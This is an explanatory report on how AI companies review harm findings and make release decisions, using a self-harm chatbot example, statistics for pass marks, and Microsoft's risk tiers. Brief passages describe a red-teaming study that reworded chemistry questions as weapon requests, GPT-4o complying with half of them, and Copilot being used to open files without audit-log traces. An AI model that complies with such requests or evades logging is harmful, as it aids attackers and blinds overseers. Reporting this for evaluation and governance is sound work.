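# How AI Companies Review Harm Findings and Decide on Releases

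## Harm findings, releases and who decides

Companies that build generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, test them for harm before and after release. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as an outcome that negatively affects people and their interests, and risk as the magnitude and likelihood of harm. A company can learn something about both from a test, but whether to release the product is a separate decision, and several people usually handle the test result before anyone makes it.

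A harm evaluation tests whether, how often and how badly an AI system produces harmful outputs or actions, or could help someone cause harm. For example, a company might test a new model on conversations about suicide and self-harm before using it in its general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI published results of this kind for ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, its automated graders judged that the new version of GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

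A finding is an evaluation result written up as a claim about a risk, with its evidence, its severity and a proposed action. The 91% alone is not a finding. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, so the remaining 9% is not the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong. The number of people exposed needs its own estimate. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users; if the share held, that is about 1.35 million people a week. A model that failed one in a hundred of them would fail 13,500 people. What counts as a failure is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

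Release means making a model or product available to users. Use by the company's own staff is called internal deployment. A release gate is a point where a release cannot proceed until a named person or body has reviewed the findings and approved the release.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers a risk. For the chatbot, this could be training the model to point people to a crisis line or filtering its replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a newer safeguard, short notes on earlier warning signs that the model can use in later conversations. The risk that remains after safeguards is called residual risk, and with this many users it will not be zero, so someone has to refuse the release or accept the risk. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to proceed despite the residual risk, so a launch with no name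 and no record does not count.

### The people involved

| Who | What they want to know about the self-harm result |
|---|---|
| Evaluator, who designs and runs the test | Where does the model fail, and would a second run show the same failures? |
| Product owner, who answers for the chatbot and its launch date | Can the launch go ahead on time, and what would a fix do to cost and quality? |
| Responsible AI or safety team, which writes the behaviour policy | How bad is a typical failure, who is exposed to it, and which policy does it breach? |
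| Legal and compliance staff | Which laws apply, whom must the company notify, and how would the file look in a lawsuit? |
| Review body, often a committee drawn from several departments | Is the evidence sound, and are the safeguards enough? |
| Executive who decides | Is the remaining risk acceptable, and on what conditions? |
| Board of directors | Do the executives follow their own procedure, and is a pattern forming across releases? |

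Job titles vary, and in a small company one person may do several of these jobs. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes four practitioners who all worked at or with the same e-commerce platform, which gives some idea of how a larger firm divides the work. A senior program manager was in charge of the protocols for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, and reported to leadership on the state of that work. A compliance lead worked on safety testing before release and tracked findings through a governance platform, tickets and quarterly reports. Another practitioner rated the severity of reported failures and judged systems against internal policy.

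Jobs like these are fairly new. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, individual advocates or model developers did what testing there was, often in response to a public incident. From 2023 on, researchers more often found dedicated roles and in-house procedures, and some companies had made good documentation part of how they judge staff performance. But practitioners still report that nobody is clearly responsible for the documents, that they cannot keep them current while models change so fast, and that the paperwork may turn into a compliance exercise. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the findings mostly describe Western companies.

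It also matters how independent the people who judge a risk are from the people who want the launch. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing the risk process, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the process, and assuring the board or a similar body that the process is adequate. In the arrangement that the Code treats as sufficient, the executive responsible for monitoring may not also run research or product development. These duties cover only what the Code calls systemic risks, so a company may organise its other reviews differently. The Code's drafters assumed that five to fifteen companies would have these duties.

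### From test to record

The route from a result to a decision has six steps. Companies merge or rename them, and a finding may go back a step several times.

1. Test. The evaluator runs the new model and the current one through the same conversations. Another language model often does the scoring. At OpenAI, grading models check that a reply contains nothing that company policy disallows, and clinicians rate a smaller set of replies themselves.

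2. Write up. The evaluator turns scores into a finding. For the chatbot it might read: the model fails mostly in long conversations, when a harmless-looking request follows earlier signs of distress; severity high; add a safeguard before launch. Many teams get stuck at about this point. The practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) ran evaluations to improve their products, to make business cases and to manage risk, with some organisational politics mixed in, and they struggled to turn the results into action.

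3. Triage. The safety team rates the severity and decides who should review the finding. Much depends on whether the model failed a blocking evaluation, meaning a test whose failure stops a release, or one that only tracks progress. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that does badly on one debugging task. That weakness should hold up a launch only if users meet it often enough or its consequences are serious enough, whereas a rare but damaging failure might block a launch even when average quality has improved.

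4. Review. The review body reads the finding, questions the evaluator and hears from the product owner. It may ask for more tests. It then recommends a course of action, or approves the release itself if the company has given it that power.

5. Decide. This is the release gate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, advises companies to set minimum thresholds and to review them as part of a "go/no-go" procedure for approving deployment. The executive can release, restrict, delay or hold back the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, an advisory group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk, and the board may reverse it.

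6. Record and report. The company files the decision with its reasons. Signatories to the EU Code must also write down the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. For the chatbot, one such condition might be a new memory feature, or a rise in bad replies in live use. Part of the record usually goes into a system card, the public document in which a company reports a model's tests and safeguards at release, and some of it may have to go to a regulator.

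OpenAI's published process for sensitive conversations has five steps: define the problem, begin to measure it, check the approach with outside experts, mitigate the risks, and continue measuring. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but none of the steps is a decision about release. A company could follow all five and still have nobody whose job is to tell the product owner that a version must wait.

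The route matters because the same test result can stop a launch, change it or leave it unchanged, depending on who receives the result and what they can do about it. If the 91% score goes to a review body that requires 95% and can hold a release, the launch stops. This may be the wrong outcome, since users then stay on the model that scored 77%. If the score goes to a product owner with a fixed launch date and control over the product's design, the chatbot will probably launch on time with an extra filter for long conversations. If it goes only to engineers who track scores from one version to the next, the release may go ahead as planned.

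### Product review and frontier review

The companies that build the most advanced models have two kinds of review, which developed separately. One of them, product review, grew out of responsible AI work on subjects such as fairness, privacy and transparency. It handles common harms, including harmful advice, biased answers and effects on vulnerable users. It has to consider users and, perhaps above all, third parties. Li and colleagues coded 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed people other than the system's user, although they warn that reported incidents are probably not representative of actual harm.

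Frontier review is newer and deals with rare, severe risks. Since 2023 several developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out which severe risks the company tests for, what each result requires, and who decides. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. Reviewers usually consider mainly what a model could enable, and less often how frequently it misbehaves. They compare its abilities with a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards.

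In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks a capability most closely only when the risk meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to realise with the tools of around 2021, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm immediately or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's framework that also includes this last criterion.

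The self-harm finding does not fit these criteria well. The people at risk come to harm one at a time, through something that was possible before AI, and the company can retrain the model when it finds a problem. So the finding goes to product review, where OpenAI had longstanding baseline tests for suicide and self-harm. It was slower to adopt one for emotional reliance, where a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* because such risks did not meet the criteria, and said in the same passage that it would continue its research on emotional well-being elsewhere. Emotional reliance joined the standard tests for future releases only that October, so until then neither the frontier criteria nor the standard release tests covered it. By that time users already had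 a version of GPT-5 that scored 50% on OpenAI's new test for emotional reliance; the updated version scored 97%. OpenAI made the test hard on purpose, so the earlier version failed less often in everyday use than on the test.

How companies count harm helps explain such gaps. OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written around new laws in California and the European Union. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Fifty separate deaths over a year, each after the person talked to the same chatbot, would be hard to describe as a single incident. Product reviewers can also miss slow harms because a test of one message or one conversation may look fine. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that warning signs can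 be spread over several conversations, and that the later ones may appear benign. After it trained ChatGPT to use that wider context, safe responses in its multi-conversation tests on suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. Li and colleagues note that incident databases record single events and tend to miss harms that accumulate, so they offer little help here.

New rules have closed only part of the gap. Signatories to the EU Code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI accordingly lists it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than evaluating models before it. Its definition centres on influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, so it does not closely fit harm to a single lonely user. The Code also includes public mental health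 among the examples that companies must draw on when they list possible risks, but a company that considers it and concludes that the risk is not systemic has no further duty under the Code to assess it. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) surveyed existing safety frameworks for harms that arise from the way AI systems engage with human emotion, and found that the frameworks address these harms narrowly or not at all.

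A minority of developers' frameworks also cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and says that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. On that argument, it is reasonable to send the self-harm finding to people other than the committee that handles biological weapons, but only if those people can also stop a release.

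## Writing up a result so that someone can decide on it

The person who decides on a release rarely sees the test itself. They see a write-up, often one of several and often close to the launch date, so the evaluator has to include everything the decision depends on. Government auditors have a standard form for reporting findings. The US Government Accountability Office's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, part of its rules for government auditing, names four elements of a finding: the criteria (the required or expected state), the condition (the situation the auditors found), the cause (the reason for the difference), and the effect (the actual or possible consequence of the difference). Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* adds a recommendation, the steps that would correct the shortfall.

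A write-up of a finding about an AI model includes the same information but needs more detail in some places. The company may have a dozen versions of the model, the same prompt can produce a good reply on one try and a bad one on the next, and often nobody knows what causes the problem.

### From a score to a finding

The evaluator first has to record the model version, the other parts of the product, the safeguards in operation, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much replies vary. These details matter because a model on its own can behave quite differently from the chatbot built around it, which adds standing instructions, search, memory of earlier conversations and filters. Public reports often leave out such details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark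 and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers' reports supplied none of these details and the outsiders' reports supplied 16.6%. Companies may document their internal tests better than their public scores, but a reviewer should probably not assume so.

The evaluator then describes what harm could happen, and to whom. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied people who test image generators for bias and the practitioners who receive their reports. All seven practitioners in the first round of interviews wanted to know what the tester had observed, why it was harmful, and to whom. But all 11 users who tried the task struggled to explain which part of an image was harmful, even when they sensed that something was wrong. On the reporting form that the researchers then built,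 testers also describe what the output would look like if the company fixed the problem. Practitioners did not necessarily plan to adopt the suggested fix, but it often showed them what the tester had objected to. Describing a better output would also help with a self-harm test. An "unsafe reply" might give information about methods, agree with the user that life is hopeless, or merely leave out a crisis line, and an evaluator who has to write a better reply must decide which of these is the problem.

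The measure and the pass mark come next. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Willem van der Maden and colleagues) separates three things that teams tend to conflate. A construct is the quality the team cares about, such as whether the chatbot responds safely to someone at risk. A measurement turns the construct into something observable, such as a grader's rating of each reply against a written policy. A criterion is the standard that counts as good enough, such as fewer than 1% unsafe replies. A team can get any one of these wrong while the other two are fine. If the policy counts every reply with a crisis line as safe, a model could score well by adding the number to bad advice, and a stricter pass mark would not help.

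The company has to set the criterion before the test, because people who already know the score will negotiate over it. It also has to decide what happens if the model fails, because that consequence makes an evaluation blocking. One practitioner in van der Maden's study worked on a product with a "groundedness" score, which rates how well answers are supported by the documents supplied. The practitioner asked what the team would do if the score came back at 0.5. The best answer was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody answered the question of whether the company would pull the product over bad scores. The team had a construct and a measurement, but without an agreed consequence its evaluation could only track the score. Tracking is reasonable for a quality such as tone, but it becomes a problem when the executive believes that a bad score would block the release.

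The reader uses the remaining entries to decide what to do with the result. The evaluator records severity separately from the failure rate. The owner is the named person who has to carry out the proposed action, often someone other than the evaluator. The deadline should fall before the release gate. If the fix is due next quarter and the launch is on Friday, the evaluator is in effect proposing to launch without the fix, and the reviewers should treat the proposal that way.

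### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator sends a new version of a chatbot 2,000 prompts about self-harm, and 14 of them get an unsafe reply. That rate of 0.7% is below the 1% limit for passing.

A different set of 2,000 prompts would probably have produced a slightly different count, so the evaluator works out a range of plausible failure rates. The usual tool is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page from its statistics handbook, gives the formula for the Wilson interval:

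$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed failure rate, 0.007; $n$ is the number of prompts, 2,000; and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the numerator, the part before the ± sign is 0.00796 and the part after it is 0.00378. The denominator is 1.00192, so the interval runs from 0.42% to 1.17%. The estimate is below the pass mark, but the upper bound is not.

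The simpler formula that most textbooks teach first, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, works badly for rare failures. With two failures in 2,000, its lower limit is negative, which is impossible. With no failures, its range is zero to zero, as if the test had proved that the model never fails, whereas the Wilson upper bound is 0.19%.

Whether the chatbot passed depends on the criterion. If the company wrote only "below 1%", the product owner can cite the measured rate of 0.7% and the safety team can cite the upper bound of 1.17%, and both will be right. For a blocking evaluation of a serious harm, the stricter reading seems better because it requires the company to show that the rate is low enough. The product owner might object that only the upper end matters, so the evaluator should use a one-sided bound, with $z$ at 1.645. This is a fair point, but that bound is 1.08%, which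 is still above 1%.

On 2,000 prompts, the upper bound of the two-sided interval falls below 1% only with 11 failures or fewer. A model with a true failure rate of 0.7% would have that few only about one time in four, so the test would usually hold back a model that met the company's standard. Using more prompts narrows the interval. With 35 failures in 5,000, the rate is again 0.7%, but the interval is 0.50–0.97%, so both the estimate and the upper bound pass. The company should choose the larger number of prompts before testing starts. If the evaluator keeps adding prompts until the upper bound falls below 1%, the interval's stated confidence level no longer holds, and the finding should at least include every run.

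The interval also covers less than many readers assume. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes a model's performance on the test questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The Wilson interval here describes performance on the wider population, but only if the 2,000 prompts are roughly a random sample of it. If the evaluator wrote 200 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, the test contains much less information than 2,000 independent prompts would, and the true range is probably wider. The formula also treats the grader's verdicts as correct, and it doesn't cover anything the evaluator left out, such as other languages or long conversations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists sample size, confidence intervals and the share of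 the distribution that a test set covers among the details a company can give outside evaluators, and the company's own reviewers need these details at least as much.

Finally, the evaluator converts the rate into a number of unsafe replies. Suppose that users have 5 million such conversations a month. A rate of 0.7% would mean 35,000 unsafe replies, with an interval of roughly 21,000 to 59,000. The true number could be lower, since the prompts, like OpenAI's, are probably harder than most real conversations, or higher, since real conversations go on for longer. A model at the 1% pass mark would produce 50,000 unsafe replies a month, a figure that whoever chose the mark may never have calculated.

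### With and without safeguards

The invented 0.7% is the rate for the chatbot as users would get it, with a filter that catches some bad replies. Suppose the evaluator also ran the prompts with the filter off and counted 60 unsafe replies, or 3.0%. The filter then stops about three in four of the unsafe replies. Reviewers would know that the product relies heavily on the filter, and that the rate would be more than four times as high if the filter broke or if the company sold the model to other developers without it.

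The argument for reporting results both with and without safeguards comes mainly from frontier review, where the worry is that someone will deliberately get round the safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. Testing it gives an estimate of what an attacker could do by tricking the model, retraining it or stealing it. Testing the model with its safeguards shows whether they work against the attacks the testers tried. Because new attacks keep appearing, this second result is only a lower bound on the harm.

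The release decision depends on both results: whether the model has dangerous abilities and whether it refuses dangerous requests. If a model has no dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests, the company can probably release it widely, even as a download. If it has no dangerous abilities but complies with dangerous requests, release may still be safe, but the company needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model. If it has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, it may be suitable for access through the company's own servers but not for download, and the company has to protect it from theft. If it has dangerous abilities and complies, the company should not release it in any form until the safeguards improve.

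Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models in a small case study, which they also summarise in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, so a knowledge test alone would have rated them about equal. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers acknowledge that their cut-offs for sorting the models, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary. The models are also now old, so the case study shows how the method works but not how risky any current product is.

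Their review of company reports, from early 2025, is perhaps more useful to someone who has to write a report. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude models without explaining how often these still refused. Meta described models as running without guardrails, yet they kept refusing some requests. An evaluator who reports a result "without safeguards" should therefore add how often the model still refused. Sometimes the developer trains a model to be useful and to refuse in a single process, so the company has to build a version without safeguards for the test. Such a version would be of little use for the self-harm finding, where the danger is ordinary failure rather than attack. Reviewers learn more there when the outer safeguards are switched off one at a time.

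### The page an executive reads

Evaluators often write for other evaluators. Staufer, Yang and colleagues interviewed ten experts on AI evaluation for *Audit Cards* (2025) and heard that evaluation reports assume a technical audience, and that policymakers read them only at a high level because they lack time and technical background. An executive with a launch date is in much the same position. NIST seems to have noticed the problem. It asked business decision-makers, as well as engineers, to comment on its draft advice about running and reporting tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

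For the invented chatbot, one page could look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | By 12 March, for a launch on 16 March |
| Result | 14 unsafe replies to 2,000 self-harm prompts: 0.7% (95% interval 0.42–1.17%) |
| Pass mark | Upper bound below 1%, agreed before the test. Not met |
| Version tested | Full chatbot with filter. Filter off: 3.0% |
| Current version, same test | 1.6% |
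| Severity | High. Three of the 14 replies gave information about methods |
| Scale | About 35,000 unsafe replies a month (21,000–59,000), if real conversations resemble the prompts |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; conversations over 20 messages; users under 18 |
| Proposed action | Delay two weeks, retrain on questions about methods, retest on 5,000 new prompts |
| Owner and deadline | Head of model training, by name; 26 March |

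The row about the current version may change the decision, because without it a delay would look like the obviously careful choice. At 1.6%, the chatbot that people already use gives about 80,000 unsafe replies a month, so a two-week delay would mean about 20,000 more unsafe replies than launching now. On these numbers, the evaluator's own proposal looks doubtful. An executive could reasonably launch the new version and retest it afterwards, but would have to accept the risk on the record because the model failed a blocking evaluation.

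A page like this leaves out the 14 replies themselves, so readers can't notice that, say, nine came from conversations in which the user claimed to be writing fiction. It also leaves out disagreements among the raters. If clinicians had split over six more replies and the evaluator had counted those as safe, the strict count would be 20, or exactly 1.0%, and even the estimate would no longer be below the pass mark. People who prepare summaries often leave out detail knowingly. One data scientist in van der Maden's study chose a single combined score over several more informative ones because colleagues would understand one number.

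The remedy is to link the summary to its evidence. Frontier laboratories write longer documents, such as OpenAI's Capabilities Reports, but a longer document does not necessarily include these links. Reuel and colleagues built a system that links each public score to the family of tests it belongs to, the particular test, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. In their example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" comes from one subset of a 500-question version of the test. The system gives researchers and policy readers separate views of the same records. A company could do something similar for an internal finding by linking each row of the summary page to the prompts, replies and ratings behind it.

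### What audit cards add

Even with every prompt and reply, a reviewer can't tell how far to trust the people who ran the test. Staufer and colleagues designed the audit card to supply this context, either as a separate document or as part of an existing report. They drew its contents from 25 earlier papers on evaluation. The card has six entries: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they evaluated it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout the card, the evaluators also have to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

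For the invented finding, a card might show that the engineers who built the filter also wrote the prompts that tested it, that they had four days, and that nobody outside the team checked the ratings. A sensible reviewer would then trust the 0.7% less and might ask for a second set of prompts. The card also has room for obsolescence criteria, which describe changes that would make the result no longer apply. The EU Code requires similar conditions alongside a release decision.

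Evaluators rarely publish these details. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 on how, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on selection, payment and conflicts of interest. None included criteria for when its results would be out of date. The scores measure how fully the evaluators reported, so a badly run test with a full report would score well. The researchers also concede that filling in cards could take time away from testing. For an internal finding, half a page on who ran the test and what would make the result out of date is probably enough.

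### When nobody knows the cause

A team can fill in every entry for a finding and still not know from the score what to change. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and 17 of the 19 practitioners they interviewed between February and May 2025 described it. The practitioners included researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketers, in organisations from fewer than five people to more than 500. Most built products on models that other companies had trained, so they could alter instructions, search and settings but not the model itself.

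The researchers coded the interviews and sorted what people did into ten practices.

| Type of work | Practice | Practitioners (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Informal first tries, or "vibe checks" | 12 |
| | Collecting user feedback | 17 |
| | Working with subject experts | 15 |
| | Automated tests | 13 |
| Designing evaluations | Turning impressions into things to test | 14 |
| | Choosing measures | 14 |
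| | Making one-off methods reusable | 11 |
| Organising the work | Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 |
| | Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| | Arguing for time and money | 10 |

The practitioners gathered plenty of evidence, but few recorded how they gathered it. Some results were too vague to trace a failure to its cause. One team believed a tester who said its chatbot seemed patronising, but could not tell whether to change the tone of the instructions, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. Other results were precise but had too many possible causes. A product may combine a model, instructions, a search system and a dozen settings, and a low score can come from any of them or from the way they interact. One practitioner described needing a separate set of tests to find a likely cause. Another said it was very hard to improve on a score of 4.6 out of ten without knowing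 what had produced it.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three remedies, based on what the more successful teams did and on earlier research. The first is to plan the evaluation together with the product. One practitioner listed the outcomes the team wanted to avoid, turned them into requirements and tied every test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement had not been met. The second is to keep a log of observations and ask subject experts whether a reply is bad and why. One team that kept such material reported saving weeks. The third is to change one thing at a time and record the date, the effect and whether the change was kept. One practitioner who did not work this way said the team often threw everything out and started again.

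These remedies are plausible and easy enough to try, but the evidence for them is weak. The researchers relied on what people said about their own work and did not compare teams that adopted the remedies with teams that did not. They also recruited through professional networks and conferences, which may have attracted people who already cared about evaluation. Better diagnosis would not have helped the team with the groundedness score, because nobody would commit to an action at any score.

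Knowing the cause of a failure is often less important for a release decision than for a repair. GAO asks auditors to develop each element of a finding only as far as it is relevant and necessary, and the same standard makes sense here. An evaluator who has no idea why the chatbot fails on questions about methods can still propose keeping the old version, blocking that topic or limiting the launch to a small group of users. Evaluators need to propose these options early. One practitioner said the response to problems raised late in development without a solution was "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later."

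## Product review: intake, risk tiers and sign-off

A company with hundreds of AI products cannot look closely at every finding. Much of product review therefore consists of sorting products by risk, so that a chatbot that talks to people in distress gets a slower review than a tool for summarising emails. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review before release, or about ten every working day, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

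### Intake

Review starts when the product team describes what it wants to release. The team may fill in a short form or write an impact assessment, a longer document on what the system is for, whom it affects and how it could harm them. The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for AI products, required an impact assessment. Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard and simplified the first step. Staff now answer a few factual questions, and software sends them the requirements that apply to their product.

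Factual questions work well for intake. For a chatbot, they might cover whether it remembers earlier conversations, whether people under 18 can use it, and whether it can act on a user's behalf. A product manager can answer these without knowing much about risk, and a reviewer can check the answers against the product. Asking a team whether its own product is "high-risk" leaves the review to the team, which has an obvious reason to say no.

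Microsoft has core requirements for every AI model, platform service or application, and scenario requirements that apply only in certain cases, such as AI agents or the most advanced models. The chatbot would have to meet the core requirements for applications and a new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation. Under this policy, teams must take steps to prevent human-like behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement, which is close to what OpenAI calls emotional reliance. Safeguards must be stronger for young people. Separating core and scenario requirements lets Microsoft add rules for a new kind of product without rewriting the rest.

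### Sorting cases by risk

Microsoft's rules divide AI applications from other companies into restricted uses, which cannot go ahead, sensitive uses, which need an extra review, and all other uses. Microsoft applies the same test for sensitive uses to its own products. A case counts as sensitive if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples are systems that prioritise access to healthcare, safety alerts in factories, and cameras in public spaces that could discourage people from assembling. The self-harm chatbot would probably count as sensitive because of the risk of injury.

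Microsoft received more than 450 sensitive-use cases in the year to June 2026, nearly a quarter of the 1,900 or so since 2019. More than 30% concerned agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. The criteria do not mention autonomy, yet Microsoft put Copilot Cowork through sensitive-use review because of its agentic capabilities, which include sending emails and managing calendars. The reviewers apparently read the criteria broadly, which seems wise because anyone writing such criteria in 2019 is unlikely to have foreseen these products.

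Risk tiers let a company set different limits for different harms. A single pass mark is easier to explain and leaves teams less to argue about, but a limit of 1% bad replies is probably too strict for a shopping assistant with a clumsy tone and too lax for a chatbot that gives out information about suicide methods. Microsoft's testers weighed errors by their possible harm when they tested the image generator MAI-Image-1. They noticed that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children that nobody had asked for. They tightened the filter, although it then blocked more harmless pictures, because they judged the risk to children to be higher.

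Tiers are also a way to ration expert time. Microsoft's product teams run baseline tests themselves, and central teams test generative AI, more capable general-purpose models and sensitive uses. The AI Red Team concentrates on new and high-impact technology, and ran more than 100 operations in 2025. Unless each operation covered many products, most of the nearly 2,500 cases did not get a red team operation.

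The tiers in this table are invented, but a company with a chatbot business could start from something like them.

| Tier | Example | Tests before launch | Who signs off | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Summaries of a user's own notes | Standard automated tests | Product owner; outsiders check a sample of these cases | User reports |
| Medium | Assistant that recommends products | Automated tests, and red-teaming by the product group | Reviewer from outside the product team | Second review after three months |
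| High | General chatbot | Blocking evaluations, ratings by clinicians, central red-teaming | Named executive, after the review body reports | Weekly failure figures; new review for any memory feature or new user group |
| Prohibited | Software that infers employees' emotions from their faces | None | Nobody can approve it | Periodic search for products that slipped through |

The main drawback of tiers is that teams will argue about the boundaries. A product manager whose launch falls just inside the high tier has a reason to understate its scope or split it into two smaller features. Spot checks on low-tier cases help, as does a rule that reopens the classification whenever the intake answers change.

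### Sign-off, conditions and review after launch

Reviewers can work in a central office or inside the product groups, and Microsoft uses both arrangements. Its Office of Responsible AI works with product teams on sensitive cases, while responsible AI "champions" in the product groups help with everyday questions. A council of corporate vice presidents, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, oversees the programme every quarter. Embedded reviewers know the product and can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, but they often work for the people who want to launch. Central reviewers are more independent and can apply one standard across many products, though they may get involved late and know less about each one.

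It is harder to tell from outside how much power the reviewers have. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Applications go through launch software, central expert reviews and various other forums. Google says that experts confirm that launches meet its standards, but it does not say in the same passage who can stop an application. Microsoft says that teams submitted their cases "to receive guidance from experts", which sounds like advice, but it says elsewhere that central oversight verifies that teams have dealt with the risks. Its account of these reviews gives the number of submissions but not of refusals or delays. If nearly all 2,500 cases went ahead, teams may have fixed their problems early, or the reviewers may rarely refuse anything.

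Reviewers may need a veto because advice is easy to ignore when a launch date is close. But the executive who gains from a launch should arguably also answer for it, and product teams probably talk more openly to reviewers who can't block them. A veto may also lead teams to consult reviewers as late as possible and blame them for every delay. A reasonable compromise is to let a reviewer's objection pause the launch until someone senior to both sides decides and signs. For low-tier launches, advice is probably enough.

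Approval usually comes with conditions. Copilot Cowork must get the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It can access only what the user can access, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and more widely in June. Copilot Health answers questions using people's health records. Its reviewers worried that answers would be poorly sourced or would miss something the user had not mentioned, such as a long flight before a pain in the calf. The team drew on a published framework for judging health sources, made the product ask follow-up questions, and had members of the public and more than 250 clinicians assess it. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected US adults, the population it had studied in its user research.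 Limiting a release to the people covered by the evidence is a sensible condition that other companies could easily adopt.

These accounts contain few results, though. Microsoft says that Cowork's tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, but doesn't give a rate or say what it compared Cowork with. The clearest example in Microsoft's report of an evaluation that can block a release is for a customer-service agent on Microsoft's website. The team runs automated checks that the agent is safe and that its answers match their sources, and halts deployment if the agent falls below the quality bar.

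After launch, reviewers need to know whether the product behaves as it did in testing. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Monitoring can also fail. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the usual audit log. Microsoft could check for harm only because it had a second set of logs. It searched more than 90 million entries and found no evidence of harm to customers. Conditions that depend on monitoring should therefore include a test of the monitoring.

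### Automated review at Meta

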